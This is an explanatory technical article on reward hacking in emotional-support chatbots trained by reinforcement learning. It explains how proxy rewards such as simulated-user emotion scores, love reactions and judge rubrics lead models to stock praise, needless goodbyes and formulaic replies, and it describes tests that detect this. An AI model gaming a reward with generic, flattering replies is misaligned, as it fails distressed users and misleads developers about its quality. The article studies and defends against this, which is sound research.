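# Template replies as reward hacking in emotional-support chatbots, and how to detect them during training

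## Training a chatbot to make people feel better

An emotional-support chatbot is a language model that talks with people in distress and tries to leave them less distressed. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning. The chatbot holds many practice conversations, a scoring system rates each one for how much better the other party feels, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The chatbot can become skilled at support this way, but it can also learn a few stock replies, such as generic praise or ready-made advice, that raise the score whatever the other person needs. Researchers call this reward hacking. A graph of the average score can look the same in both cases.

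### Emotional support and its strategies

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of the task that much of the field uses. In an emotional-support conversation, the user is in a bad emotional state, and a supporter who doesn't know that state beforehand tries to make the emotion less intense. The conversation is meant to resemble a talk with a friend or relative rather than therapy. Liu and colleagues divided it into three stages: exploration, where the supporter finds out what is wrong; comforting; and action, where the supporter helps the user do something about it. They adapted these stages from a framework for teaching helping skills, but replaced its middle stage, insight, with comforting, because insight involves reinterpreting someone's behaviour, which is risky for a supporter without much experience. Supporters can change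 the order of the stages to suit the user.

Within these stages, a supporter uses support strategies, which are the kinds of move they can make in a reply. Liu and colleagues defined seven strategies, plus a category for anything else, and built ESConv, a dataset in which every supporter message is labelled with one of these eight categories.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
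|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem or the feelings | 20.9% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Praises or encourages the user | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes something to try | 15.6% |
| Self-disclosure | Mentions a similar feeling or experience | 9.4% |
| Reflection of feelings | Names the user's emotion | 7.8% |
| Information | Offers facts that bear on the problem | 6.1% |
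| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the problem in other words | 5.9% |
| Others | Pleasantries and everything else | 18.1% |

ESConv holds 1,053 conversations between paid crowdworkers. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. Supporters picked a strategy before writing each message, so the strategy labels mostly record what they meant to do. Users rated the intensity of their negative emotion from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. That fall probably overstates how much the supporters helped, because one criterion for keeping a conversation was an improvement of at least one point. The dataset still became a standard resource. Its paper had 330 citations on Google Scholar by June 2025, according to the review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026).

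In an ESConv experiment directly relevant to stock replies, Liu and colleagues trained a small chatbot to choose a strategy based on the conversation so far and then write a matching reply. They compared it with a version that chose strategies at random, in the same overall proportions as the human supporters. Over 100 conversations, people preferred the first version 56 times and the random one 36 times. Both versions used roughly the right mix of strategies, so the difference came from timing. When people judged which chatbot comforted better, the first version led 47 to 39, which was not statistically significant, so comforting seems to depend less on timing than most other strategies do.

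### Reinforcement learning on a dialogue

Reinforcement learning needs a policy and a reward. The policy π is the chatbot, treated as a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply given the conversation so far. The reward *r* is a number that rates how well the conversation went, and in dialogue it often arrives only at the end. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, *J*(π) = E[*r*], averaged over all the conversations that π might have.

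The chatbot samples replies until the conversation ends, then receives a reward. An algorithm changes the model's weights to make replies more probable if they led to a higher reward than expected. The two algorithms that matter most here differ in how they estimate the expected reward.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second estimator to predict the reward from any given point in the dialogue. If the result beats the prediction, the replies that led to it become more likely, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the estimator. It samples several attempts from the same starting point and compares each with the group:

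*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four dialogues with the same opening earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5, so GRPO makes the replies in the last dialogue more likely and those in the first two less likely, and leaves those in the third about as likely as before. Both algorithms use only the rewards, so if the last dialogue scored 0.9 because it contained a pleasing stock phrase, that phrase becomes more likely.

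Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A series of checkpoints lets them see when a habit appeared.

### RLVER: a simulated user as the source of reward

Thousands of practice conversations with distressed people would be slow and ethically hard to defend, so researchers use language models that play a person in distress and report how that person feels. The most fully documented case of training with these simulated users comes from the technology company Tencent. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chatbot was trained against SAGE, a simulator the same group had built to test chatbots. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator itself.

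Each simulated user starts from a written persona (age, occupation, hobbies, way of speaking), a background story about what has gone wrong, a goal for the conversation, and a hidden intention. The hidden intention is what the user really wants from the talk, and the chatbot never sees it. The background also sets out in advance which kinds of reply will raise this user's mood and which will lower it. A turn then goes as follows:

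1. The chatbot replies to the user's latest message.
2. The language model behind the user works out what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, and how this persona would feel about it.
3. It turns that analysis into a change of between −10 and +10 in an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100.
4. It writes the user's next message in a mood that matches the new score. The instructions allow it to hint at the hidden intention but not to reveal it.

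The dialogue stops when the score reaches 100 and the user says a contented goodbye, when the score falls to about zero, or when the dialogue reaches the turn limit. The limit is ten turns in the main text of the RLVER paper and eight in its appendix. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing, spread almost evenly over eight hidden intentions.

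| What the simulated user wants | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 | 11 |
| Deep empathy, beyond simple comfort | 64 | 13 |
| Someone who listens while they vent | 63 | 12 |
| Sincere praise for specific things they did | 57 | 13 |
| Help to reflect on themselves and grow | 66 | 13 |
| A critical analysis of the problem | 66 | 12 |
| An explanation of why other people acted as they did | 60 | 11 |
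| Advice that really helps | 58 | 15 |

In the first four rows, the user wants emotional support, and in the last four, help with thinking. Each group accounts for 250 of the 500 training scenarios. A chatbot that only soothes and praises therefore doesn't give half of its users what they came for. Whether this lowers its score depends on how strictly the simulated user sticks to the hidden intention.

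To check the emotion score, Zhang and colleagues showed 100 dialogue contexts to four people and asked whether the user's mood should go up or down. The simulator agreed with them 85.3% of the time on average, while the people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. This is decent support for the direction of each change, but the test didn't measure the size. Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 between the final emotion score and ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use to judge helping relationships. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one language model, DeepSeek-V3, both played the users and filled in the questionnaire from their simulated thoughts.

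The chatbot was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model not specially prepared for emotional support. Wang and colleagues trained it with PPO and with GRPO, each with and without an instruction to write private reasoning before every reply. They measured results with the Sentient Benchmark, the average final emotion score over the 100 test scenarios. The original model scored 13.3. PPO with the reasoning step raised the score to 79.2, close to the best commercial models of June 2025, and the other three versions scored between 61.7 and 72.0. With the best version, the share of dialogues in which the user reached the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In a separate test on everyday chat, also with simulated users, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

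The sixfold rise shows that training raised the reward, but it is much weaker evidence of empathy. The test scenarios were new to the chatbot, but DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, with the same eight intentions and the same scale. Any behavior that scored well in training for the wrong reasons would therefore score well again in the test. The 79.2 also comes from the milder of the two simulated users that the group tried.

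### Other stand-ins for feeling better

RLVER's emotion score is a proxy reward, a number that training maximises in place of the real aim. Other groups have chosen different proxies.

One option is to reward the chatbot for the predicted fall in a user's distress. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite weak supporter messages in ESConv conversations and continue the dialogue from there. A model then predicted how far the user's negative emotion would have dropped by the end, and that prediction was the reward. When 15 people tried the resulting chatbots, the one trained on rewritten conversations and another trained on wholly invented ones both scored 3.5 out of 5 for comforting. For helpfulness, the first scored 4.2 and the second 2.7. Hong and colleagues found that the second chatbot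 only empathised and offered no useful suggestions. The figures are rough because so few people took part, but they show how a chatbot can comfort people well enough without helping them.

A second option is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge (another language model) applies to each reply. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a new rubric at every turn. The rubric sets weights for understanding the user, validating the emotion and strengthening the user's ability to act, and the reward is the weighted average of the judge's marks. The paper also re-tests RLVER with other judges and gets lower scores than the original 79.2.

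Real users' reactions are a third source. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta's assistant, a tenth of which had received a "love" reaction. The replies it scored highest were often warm, emotional farewells, and one of the paper's examples contains the stock phrase "I'm here for you".

### Reward hacking and the template reply

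Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises its expected value while lowering the expected value of the true reward, which measures what the designers want. They proved that this is nearly always possible in principle. If the chatbot may adopt any policy, including ones that choose at random, a proxy is safe only when one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it gives every behaviour the same mark. The practical question is therefore whether the chatbot has learned to exploit the proxy during training.

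People who train chatbots generally use the term "reward hacking" more loosely, to mean raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended aim. This looser sense suits emotional support better, because a stock reply may fail to help the user without doing any harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score tends to go with real quality. Under stronger optimisation, surface features that merely accompany quality, such as length, politeness or agreement, can come to dominate the score because they are easier to produce than quality itself.

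In emotional support, the shortcut is often a template reply, meaning a reply or a fixed sequence of strategies that the chatbot uses in much the same way whatever the user needs. RLVER reports that versions trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe phrases such as "You're not alone", but it doesn't say how often they used them. These versions still scored 61.7 and 68.3, around five times the original model's 13.3.

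Template replies can offer advice instead of sympathy. Under the same group's instructions for labelling strategies, advice counts as general if it would work just as well for anyone else with the same problem. A fixed sequence can also be a template, even if the wording changes each time, as when a chatbot always names the feeling, then praises the user, then suggests a walk.

Unlike a template, a skilled reply depends on what the user needs. Suppose two users both begin by describing the same bad day at work, but one wants praise for standing up to a manager and the other wants to know why the manager behaved that way. A skilled supporter says different things to them.

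A single reply can't show which of the two a chatbot has learned, because a generic reply is sometimes the right one. Huang and colleagues point out that one user may need reassurance at first, understanding later and practical guidance last. "That sounds really hard, I'm listening" may be what a person wants in the first minute, and it would suit thousands of other people equally well. The human supporters in ESConv offered affirmation and reassurance at a fairly steady rate throughout a conversation. Giving that same sentence to a user who has asked twice what to do next would count against a chatbot, and detecting this takes many conversations with users whose needs differ.

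## Why training can settle on generic replies

At the start of training, a chatbot often misreads what a user needs. A stock reply works about equally well for everyone, so it can earn a higher reward than a serious attempt to help. Training then makes the stock reply more common, and the chatbot gets less practice at working out what users need, which would eventually have earned it higher rewards.

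### Praise against a tailored reply

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each user has one of four equally common needs, and the chatbot isn't told which. It can either give generic praise or tailor its reply to one of the four needs. Generic praise raises any user's emotion score by 4 points. A tailored reply raises the score by 10 points if the user has that need and lowers it by 4 if they don't.

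If the chatbot reads the need correctly with probability *p*, a tailored reply is worth on average

10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 4.

Praise is always worth 4, so tailoring pays better only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Accuracy *p* | Average gain from a tailored reply | Gain from praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (guessing) | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.57 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 4 |

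If a chatbot reads users correctly twice as often as chance, its tailored replies still earn one point less than praise. If it read every user correctly, tailored replies would earn two and a half times as much as praise, but training only compares replies that the chatbot can produce now. Training therefore pushes the chatbot towards praise even when its accuracy at reading users is above chance (0.25), as long as it is below 0.57.

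The example assumes that every user gives some reward for praise. RLVER describes its standard simulated user in much this way, since general encouragement may improve the user's mood even if the reply misses the user's goal. A stricter user ought to help, because if praise earned no reward, tailoring would become the better choice at an accuracy of 2/7, or about 0.29. But when Wang and colleagues trained with PPO against a stricter simulated user, the chatbot scored lower on the standard test: 66.4 instead of 79.2 with a reasoning step, and 19.8 instead of 61.7 without one. The stricter user also revealed less about what it wanted, which would lower *p*, so the experiment can't separate this effect from that of giving less reward for praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak chatbot got too little positive feedback from this user to find out what worked.

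### How the template locks in

Let *q* be the share of replies that are tailored. The average reward per reply is then

*J* = 4(1 − *q*) + *q*(14*p* − 4) = 4 + *q*(14*p* − 8).

While *p* is below 4/7, the bracket is negative, so lowering *q* raises the reward. Lowering *q* also weakens the incentive to read users more accurately. One extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.07 points to the average reward if half of all replies are tailored, but only 0.003 if 2% are.

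Sampling makes this worse. RLVER's GRPO runs compared four attempts at a time. If 2% of replies are tailored and the rest are praise, all four attempts will be praise about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). Each attempt then earns 4 points, which is also the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Larger groups help somewhat. The chance that a group contains a tailored reply rises from about 8% with four attempts to 15% with eight and 28% with sixteen.

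When a group does contain one tailored reply, that reply becomes more likely if it was based on a correct reading of the user and less likely if it wasn't. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives a lone tailored reply an advantage of +1.73 or −1.73 regardless of how many points it gained or lost. In these groups, tailored replies therefore become more common once *p* passes 0.5 instead of 0.57. In versions of GRPO without this division, the threshold stays at 0.57.

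Real emotion scores are noisy, so four praise replies would rarely earn exactly the same reward, but the noise doesn't help the chatbot learn to tailor its replies. If the four earn 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1, the standard deviation is only 0.07, so the last reply gets an advantage of +1.41, nearly as large as a correct tailored reply would get. The update then favours whichever wording of praise happened to score best.

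PPO avoids the problem of identical groups because it compares each reply with a predicted reward. But once the predicted reward for praise settles at 4, PPO also learns nothing new from praise, and tailored replies still make up only 2% of its data.

A chatbot can escape lock-in, but recovery would be slow, and a training run may end first. If the chatbot's accuracy rose to 0.8, each tailored reply would earn 3.2 points more than praise, and it would usually outscore the other replies in the rare groups that contained one. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) recommends spending training time on conversations where the chatbot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because those are the ones where comparing attempts is informative.

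### One reward for many turns

So far, the example has given each reply its own reward, but RLVER rewards the dialogue as a whole. This can encourage the chatbot to ask what someone needs, which is often the best way to find out. Suppose a question earns nothing itself but raises the chatbot's accuracy to 0.8 for the rest of the conversation. A reward that covers only the current reply would never favour the question. When the reward covers the whole dialogue, the result depends on its length. Over two turns, a question followed by a tailored reply earns 7.2 points, while praising twice earns 8. Over three turns, asking first earns 14.4 and praising every time earns 12.

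A single reward for a whole dialogue doesn't show which turn helped. Suppose GRPO compares four dialogues of five turns each. Three consist entirely of praise and gain 20 points each. The fourth has four praise replies and one correct tailored reply, and gains 26. Its reward is above the group's mean, so GRPO makes all five replies more likely, including the four that were only praise.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a counselling chatbot write up to four replies to a simulated patient. They likewise averaged the replies' scores and applied one advantage to all of them.

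These errors cancel out over many dialogues. In the example, praise also becomes less likely in the three dialogues that scored below the mean, and that effect is larger. But this takes a lot of data, because the 6-point difference between a correct tailored reply and praise is mixed with mood changes caused by other turns. A chatbot that tailors only 2% of its replies produces few examples to learn from. One remedy is to credit each turn separately, but this has to leave some reward for questions that help in later turns.

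### Cases with counts

The example shows that training can settle on a template, but whether it does in practice has to be tested. In four projects, researchers trained a chatbot on people's reactions or preferences and measured how its replies changed.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports the largest test, which compared three versions of Meta's assistant in a live product. Training rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). It also rewarded predicted "love" reactions, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version.

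| Weight on "love" | Messages containing "bye" | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | −16% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. During training, the assistant learned from this correlation to say goodbye even when nobody was leaving. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the assistant said goodbye each time.

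Both versions trained for love reactions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. This matters more for emotional support than the goodbyes do, because a chatbot that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to learn what the user needs. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so users seemed to like the change in the conversations where it could do the most harm.

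The Meta researchers saw reward hacking only in the version with the highest weight. Yet about 60% of the rise in "bye" had already occurred in the middle version, so counting the word revealed a change that wasn't obvious from reading the replies. The drift was still partial, since 97% of messages didn't contain the word even in the most heavily trained version.

The problem is older than today's large language models. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) let people chat online with a range of small chatbots and kept about 45,000 exchanges. They then used offline reinforcement learning, training new chatbots on this fixed record without new conversations. The rewards included positive sentiment and laughter in the person's replies. A penalty kept the best versions close to the original model's language.

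Jaques and colleagues noticed that the chatbots had become more polite, cheerful and supportive after training. To measure the shift, they counted phrases from lists they had written, including compliments such as "you're the best" and supportive lines such as "you're not alone". The chatbots trained to make people laugh were especially supportive and cheerful. Because the researchers chose the phrases after seeing the change, the counts can confirm what they had noticed but can't reveal other templates.

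The ratings from new users are stronger evidence that something went wrong. On a seven-point scale, the original model scored 4.05 for diversity, and the best two trained versions scored 2.65 and 2.30. They also scored lower for overall quality, although the margins of error overlap. But the trained versions drew more positive reactions from users, which is what the reward was meant to capture. An earlier paper from the project, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), found a similar mismatch. The version that earned the most reward in its best conversations wasn't the one that people rated highest.

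Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset caused this by leading the chatbots to concentrate on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. That would be an extreme form of lock-in, because a chatbot trained on a fixed set of conversations never gets feedback on replies that aren't in it.

In the most detailed recent case, Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter counselling chatbot on 10,000 samples from counselling conversations, using a reward model that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. Over 200 training steps, the reward model's score kept rising, but so did the share of replies that began with "Okay", which went from almost none to about 60% on 1,000 conversations outside the training data.

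Baldo and colleagues used MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health support conversations, to check whether the replies were improving. The score peaked at 3.69, then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of training. With a second language model as the judge, the fall was similar, from 3.85 to 3.59. By far the largest drop, from 3.29 to 2.52, was in the part of the benchmark that covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. No other part fell by more than 0.25, so the chatbot had become much more formulaic but only somewhat worse in other respects.

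Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies do it. Other patterns affected more of the reply, such as several questions stacked together or a closing question that offered two options. By the end of training, over 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 such patterns, and the average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. A language model had compiled the list by looking for suspicious habits in a parallel training run, so the list includes some behaviour that would be fine in moderation. The increase during training is therefore more informative than the final level.

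Training on longer exchanges with a simulated patient didn't prevent the problem. The reward model was now given the chatbot's earlier replies, so it could in principle penalize repetition, but the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Some of the same patterns appeared, including the stacked questions.

The template a chatbot learns depends on which replies earn a high reward. Training on love reactions led Meta's assistant to ask fewer questions, whereas the counselling chatbot, trained on the psychologists' preferences, learned to ask too many at once. A list of stock phrases from one project may therefore miss the template in another.

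Counting phrases also misses replies that repeat the same strategies in different words. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) sorted supportive moves into ten strategies and measured how often a strategy used in one reply recurred in the next. They used GRPO to train two small models to maximise the score of a reward model built from preferences between counselling replies. The table compares each trained model with the original, which was only instructed to respond empathically.

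| | 1.7B model, original | 1.7B model, trained | 4B model, original | 4B model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy as judged by a language model (1–5) | 3.60 | 4.42 | 3.75 | 4.62 |
| Chance that a strategy returns in the next reply | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Different strategies per reply (out of 10) | 4.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Words per reply | 70 | 199 | 75 | 205 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a reward for quality alone doesn't teach a model to vary its strategies, and the second row supports this. But the third row probably explains most of the increase in repetition. A chatbot that used an average of 6.4 of the ten strategies per reply, chosen at random, would repeat a given strategy 64% of the time, almost exactly the smaller trained model's rate. The models seem to have learned to put most of the strategies into every reply. That can also work as a template, because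 a long reply with some sympathy, some advice and a question covers several needs without the chatbot working out which one the user has.

The experiment can't show how these habits would develop in a real conversation. Zhan and colleagues had the models write each reply as the next turn in an existing conversation between two people, so the models never continued from their own earlier replies.

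### Cases that rest on impressions

RLVER is the closest published match to the worked example, but its evidence for templates is weaker. Wang and colleagues had the impression that versions without a reasoning step drifted towards lines such as "I'm here for you", but they reported no count. They also noticed more varied language in versions with the step. This difference is plausible because reasoning about the user before replying could raise *p* and make tailoring worthwhile sooner.

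One of their results doesn't fit this impression well. A language model rated the trained chatbots on five skills, and the one trained using PPO without the reasoning step did best at crafting solutions, scoring 3.77 out of 5. On that scale, 3 means a specific suggestion and 4 means support suited to the user's state and needs. A chatbot that only offered reassurance shouldn't score so well. The stock lines may have been common in only some of the models or appeared alongside useful advice.

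*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* includes a dialogue in which three chatbots talk to the same simulated user about a conflict. The untrained model keeps offering broad relationship advice, and the emotion score ends at 45. The RLVER model agrees with the user's hostile view of the conflict, and the score falls to 10. The paper's own chatbot identifies that the user wants recognition for creative work, and the score reaches 98. This illustrates how misplaced support can backfire, but it is one example, selected to show the new method at its best.

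*Echo-N1* (2025) describes a clear case of reward hacking in a companion chatbot meant for emotional conversation. The developers used general-purpose language models to judge whether a reply sounded human or machine-made, and rewarded the chatbot for sounding human. The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. The developers saved these replies as difficult test cases for other judges, then trained their own judge. However, they describe the replies as strange, which isn't the same as generic.

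## Testing the reward before training starts

A developer can find out whether a reward favours template replies before training a chatbot on it. The checks need only the scoring system, some practice conversations and a set of replies, so they cost far less than a training run. One is to replace good replies with empty ones and see whether the score falls. Another is to keep the reply and change what the user wants. A third is to run whole conversations with a chatbot that always gives the same reply and see how well it scores.

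### Replacing good replies with empty ones

This test uses conversations in which a reply suited the user well. The tester replaces that reply with one that sounds supportive but would suit anyone, leaves everything else the same, and scores both versions. If the score doesn't fall, training will probably favour generic replies, because they are easier to produce.

In *EMPA*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a system they had built to evaluate emotional-support chatbots. A simulated user talks with the chatbot, and a separate judge marks the chatbot's replies against a rubric. In 98 conversations, the researchers replaced the original reply with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell by 4.36 points on average, and it fell in 81.6% of the conversations. The average drop is large, since a single reply can earn at most about 5.2 points.

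The rubric includes a rule to penalise showy, insincere empathy, so the test partly checks whether the judge follows it. A reward without such a rule could do much worse. Even with the rule, about 15 of the 98 empty replies scored higher than the replies they replaced. These exceptions matter more than the average, because training makes the highest-scoring kinds of reply more common. A developer should read them and look for what they share.

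### How EMPA scores a reply

EMPA's score depends on how well a reply fits what the user needs. The judge first rates the size of three needs: to be understood, to have one's feelings recognised, and to feel able to act. It then marks each reply on all three. Progress earns 0, 1 or 3 points, and harm costs between 2 and 5. If *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the sizes of the needs and *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the reply's marks, the score is

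Δ*E* = (*v*₁*n*₁ + *v*₂*n*₂ + *v*₃*n*₃) / √(*n*₁² + *n*₂² + *n*₃²).

The top line gives more weight to marks on larger needs. The bottom line stops scores from growing just because a user has larger needs overall. EMPA records needs as negative numbers and then reverses the sign, which gives the same result.

One of EMPA's sample users has left her job to study for a graduate entrance exam. She mostly wants someone to affirm that decision, and slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her. Suppose the judge rates her needs at 4 for understanding, 6 for feelings and 12 for ability to act. These ratings combine to √(16 + 36 + 144) = 14. The ratings and the marks below are invented.

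| Reply | Marks (understanding, feelings, ability to act) | Score | Score if the needs were 12, 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises her tiredness and restores her faith in the decision | 0, 1, 3 | 3.00 | 1.29 |
| Recognises her tiredness and gives her a new view of the problem | 3, 1, 0 | 1.29 | 3.00 |
| Does a little of everything | 1, 1, 1 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Offers a slogan | −2, −2, −2 | −3.14 | −3.14 |

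The top two replies earn the same marks in a different order, but the one that meets her main need scores more than twice as much as the other.

EMPA compares this score with a simpler one, which rose by 1.65 points on average when empty replies replaced good ones and fell in only 25.5% of pairs. It is unclear whether this shows that an ordinary language-model judge prefers platitudes, because the paper doesn't define the simpler score in its appendix and describes it in two incompatible ways elsewhere. A table labels it a language model judging directly, without a rubric, while the text calls it a magnitude term, which would measure how strong a reply's marks are regardless of whether they are good or bad.

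If the score is a magnitude, the rise may not reflect any preference for platitudes. Magnitude is usually calculated as √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + *v*₃²), which ignores minus signs. In the example, the slogan has a magnitude of 3.46 and the best reply 3.16, so the slogan scores higher even though the judge gave it a negative score on every need. The 1.65 is therefore poor evidence about direct judges, and a developer who plans to use one should run the substitution test on that judge.

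### Keeping the reply and changing the need

A reward can pass the substitution test by giving high scores to good writing, even if the scores don't depend on the user. Changing only what the user wants, while keeping the conversation and the reply the same, tests for this. A reply that suited the original need should then lose points.

Zhang and colleagues did this with 251 replies that had all scored above zero for the original user, averaging 2.61. They turned some of the user's high priorities into low ones and added matching preferences, such as a dislike of abstract jargon. The score fell in 72.5% of pairs. The mean change was −1.22, but the median was only −0.17.

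The median change was −0.17, so in half of the pairs the score fell by 0.17 or less, stayed the same or rose. For the mean to be −1.22, scores in the other half must have fallen by more than 2 points on average. EMPA's score therefore responded strongly to the change of need for some replies and hardly at all for many others, where a template could still score well.

Part of the reason may be how EMPA measures needs. A user's priority for a need contributes at most 9 of the 21 points for understanding, and at most 9 of the 27 points for each of the other two needs. The rest come from features such as how complicated the situation is and how openly the user shows emotion, so reversing a priority can leave the overall balance of needs much the same.

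The formula can also favor replies that do a little of everything. In the worked example, the reply of this kind scores 1.57 both before and after the user's needs change, and it beats a more insightful reply aimed at the wrong need. EMPA deducts nothing for unneeded help unless the judge marks it as harmful. Long replies that combine sympathy, advice and a question, like those some trained models learned to produce, could therefore score well for almost any user. EMPA's empty replies didn't include this kind, so a developer should add it to the substitution test.

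Other need-based rewards can have the same weakness. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single reward or fixed weights may encourage generally helpful replies that miss the user's current need. Its reward weights emotional relief and better understanding according to what the user currently needs. But the two weights always add up to 1, so a reply that improves both equally earns the same reward whatever the weights are. The paper's simulated user is meant to react badly to a reply that doesn't match the need, which may prevent this problem in practice, and the swapped-need test would show whether it does.

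Some of the fall in EMPA's test could also be due to chance. A judge's scores vary from one scoring to the next, so replies chosen for their positive scores will include some that scored well by luck. Those would tend to score lower the second time, even for the same user. Scoring every original pair twice, without changing the need, would show how much of the fall is due to chance.

Comparing all three scores shows what weighting by need contributes. The score in the middle row is a simple weighted sum of the judge's rubric marks, used in place of EMPA's formula.

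| Score | Fell with an empty reply | Fell with a changed need | Unchanged with a changed need |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA's full score | 81.6% | 72.5% | 3.2% |
| Rubric marks in a weighted sum | 85.9% | 46.2% | 44.2% |
| "Direct judge" or "magnitude" | 25.5% | 29.1% | 52.2% |

The weighted sum caught empty replies slightly more often than the full score did, so the rubric seems to be enough to catch them. The formula helped when the need changed. The two scores use different scales, so the larger average changes that Zhang and colleagues also cite for the full score can't be compared with the weighted sum's.

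### Running a chatbot with one fixed reply

Replacing single replies can't show how much a template would earn over a whole conversation. A simulated user might like one line of praise and lose patience with the fifth, or its mood might drift upwards whatever the chatbot does. A fixed-reply baseline measures this directly:

1. Write a few simple chatbots. One always praises, one always sympathises, one always gives general advice, and one does a little of each in every reply.
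2. Give each of them several wordings. A simulated user may object to an identical sentence, while a trained chatbot could repeat the same idea in different words.
3. Run each chatbot several times through all the scenarios, and record the final score separately for each hidden intention.
4. Compare the results with those of the untrained chatbot and of a much stronger model.

In RLVER, the scores of chatbots trained without a reasoning step rose from 13.3 to over 60. This baseline would show how much of that rise could have come from stock reassurance. Stock reassurance could explain most of the rise if a chatbot that always sympathised scored 55 with the same simulated users, but little of it if that chatbot scored 20.

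The breakdown by hidden intention matters as much as the average. A chatbot that always praises should do better with users who want praise than with users who want a critical analysis. If it does about equally well with both, the emotion score depends little on the hidden intention. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to separate the results. It tested 15 models in four kinds of emotional conversation. All 15 did well at rapport-building, and all but the smallest scored above zero at comforting, but every one left the user worse off when it had to hold a boundary under pressure. In some of those conversations, the researchers saw long, polite, template-like replies that missed the user's concern. An average over all four kinds could hide a reward that favours templates in only one of them.

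Most published uses of this kind of baseline come from other areas. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a do-nothing test on τ-bench, where a chatbot serves simulated customers. A chatbot that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, because in some tasks the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged. One that output all the data passed 40% and 9.6%, respectively. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar problem in 5 of 115 retail tasks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a model that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt had a win rate of 86.5% on a benchmark with a language-model judge.

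*LUDIUS* (2026) comes closer to emotional support. It evaluates household robots, and a judge rates their support from 1 to 7. The judge's instructions include a sample reply rated 4, which expresses understanding, adds generic encouragement and then gives advice. The researchers set the pass mark at 5 so that a reply had to be better than that sample. However, another sample, rated 6, thanks the user, empathises, praises and encourages, which could also become a template. A pass mark based on one generic reply may therefore still allow other templates to pass.

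### Why a stricter simulated user may not help

If fixed replies score well, making the simulated user harder to please may not solve the problem. RLVER shows why with a strict simulated user whose mood improved only when a reply addressed its goal.

Wang and colleagues compared the strict simulated user with the standard, more receptive one by measuring each user's strategy acceptance rate. They gave both users the same passages from existing conversations, each followed by a reply that used a known strategy, and counted the reply as accepted if the emotion score rose. The receptive user accepted 52.4% of replies and the strict one 33.1%. This check is useful before training because both users react to identical conversations.

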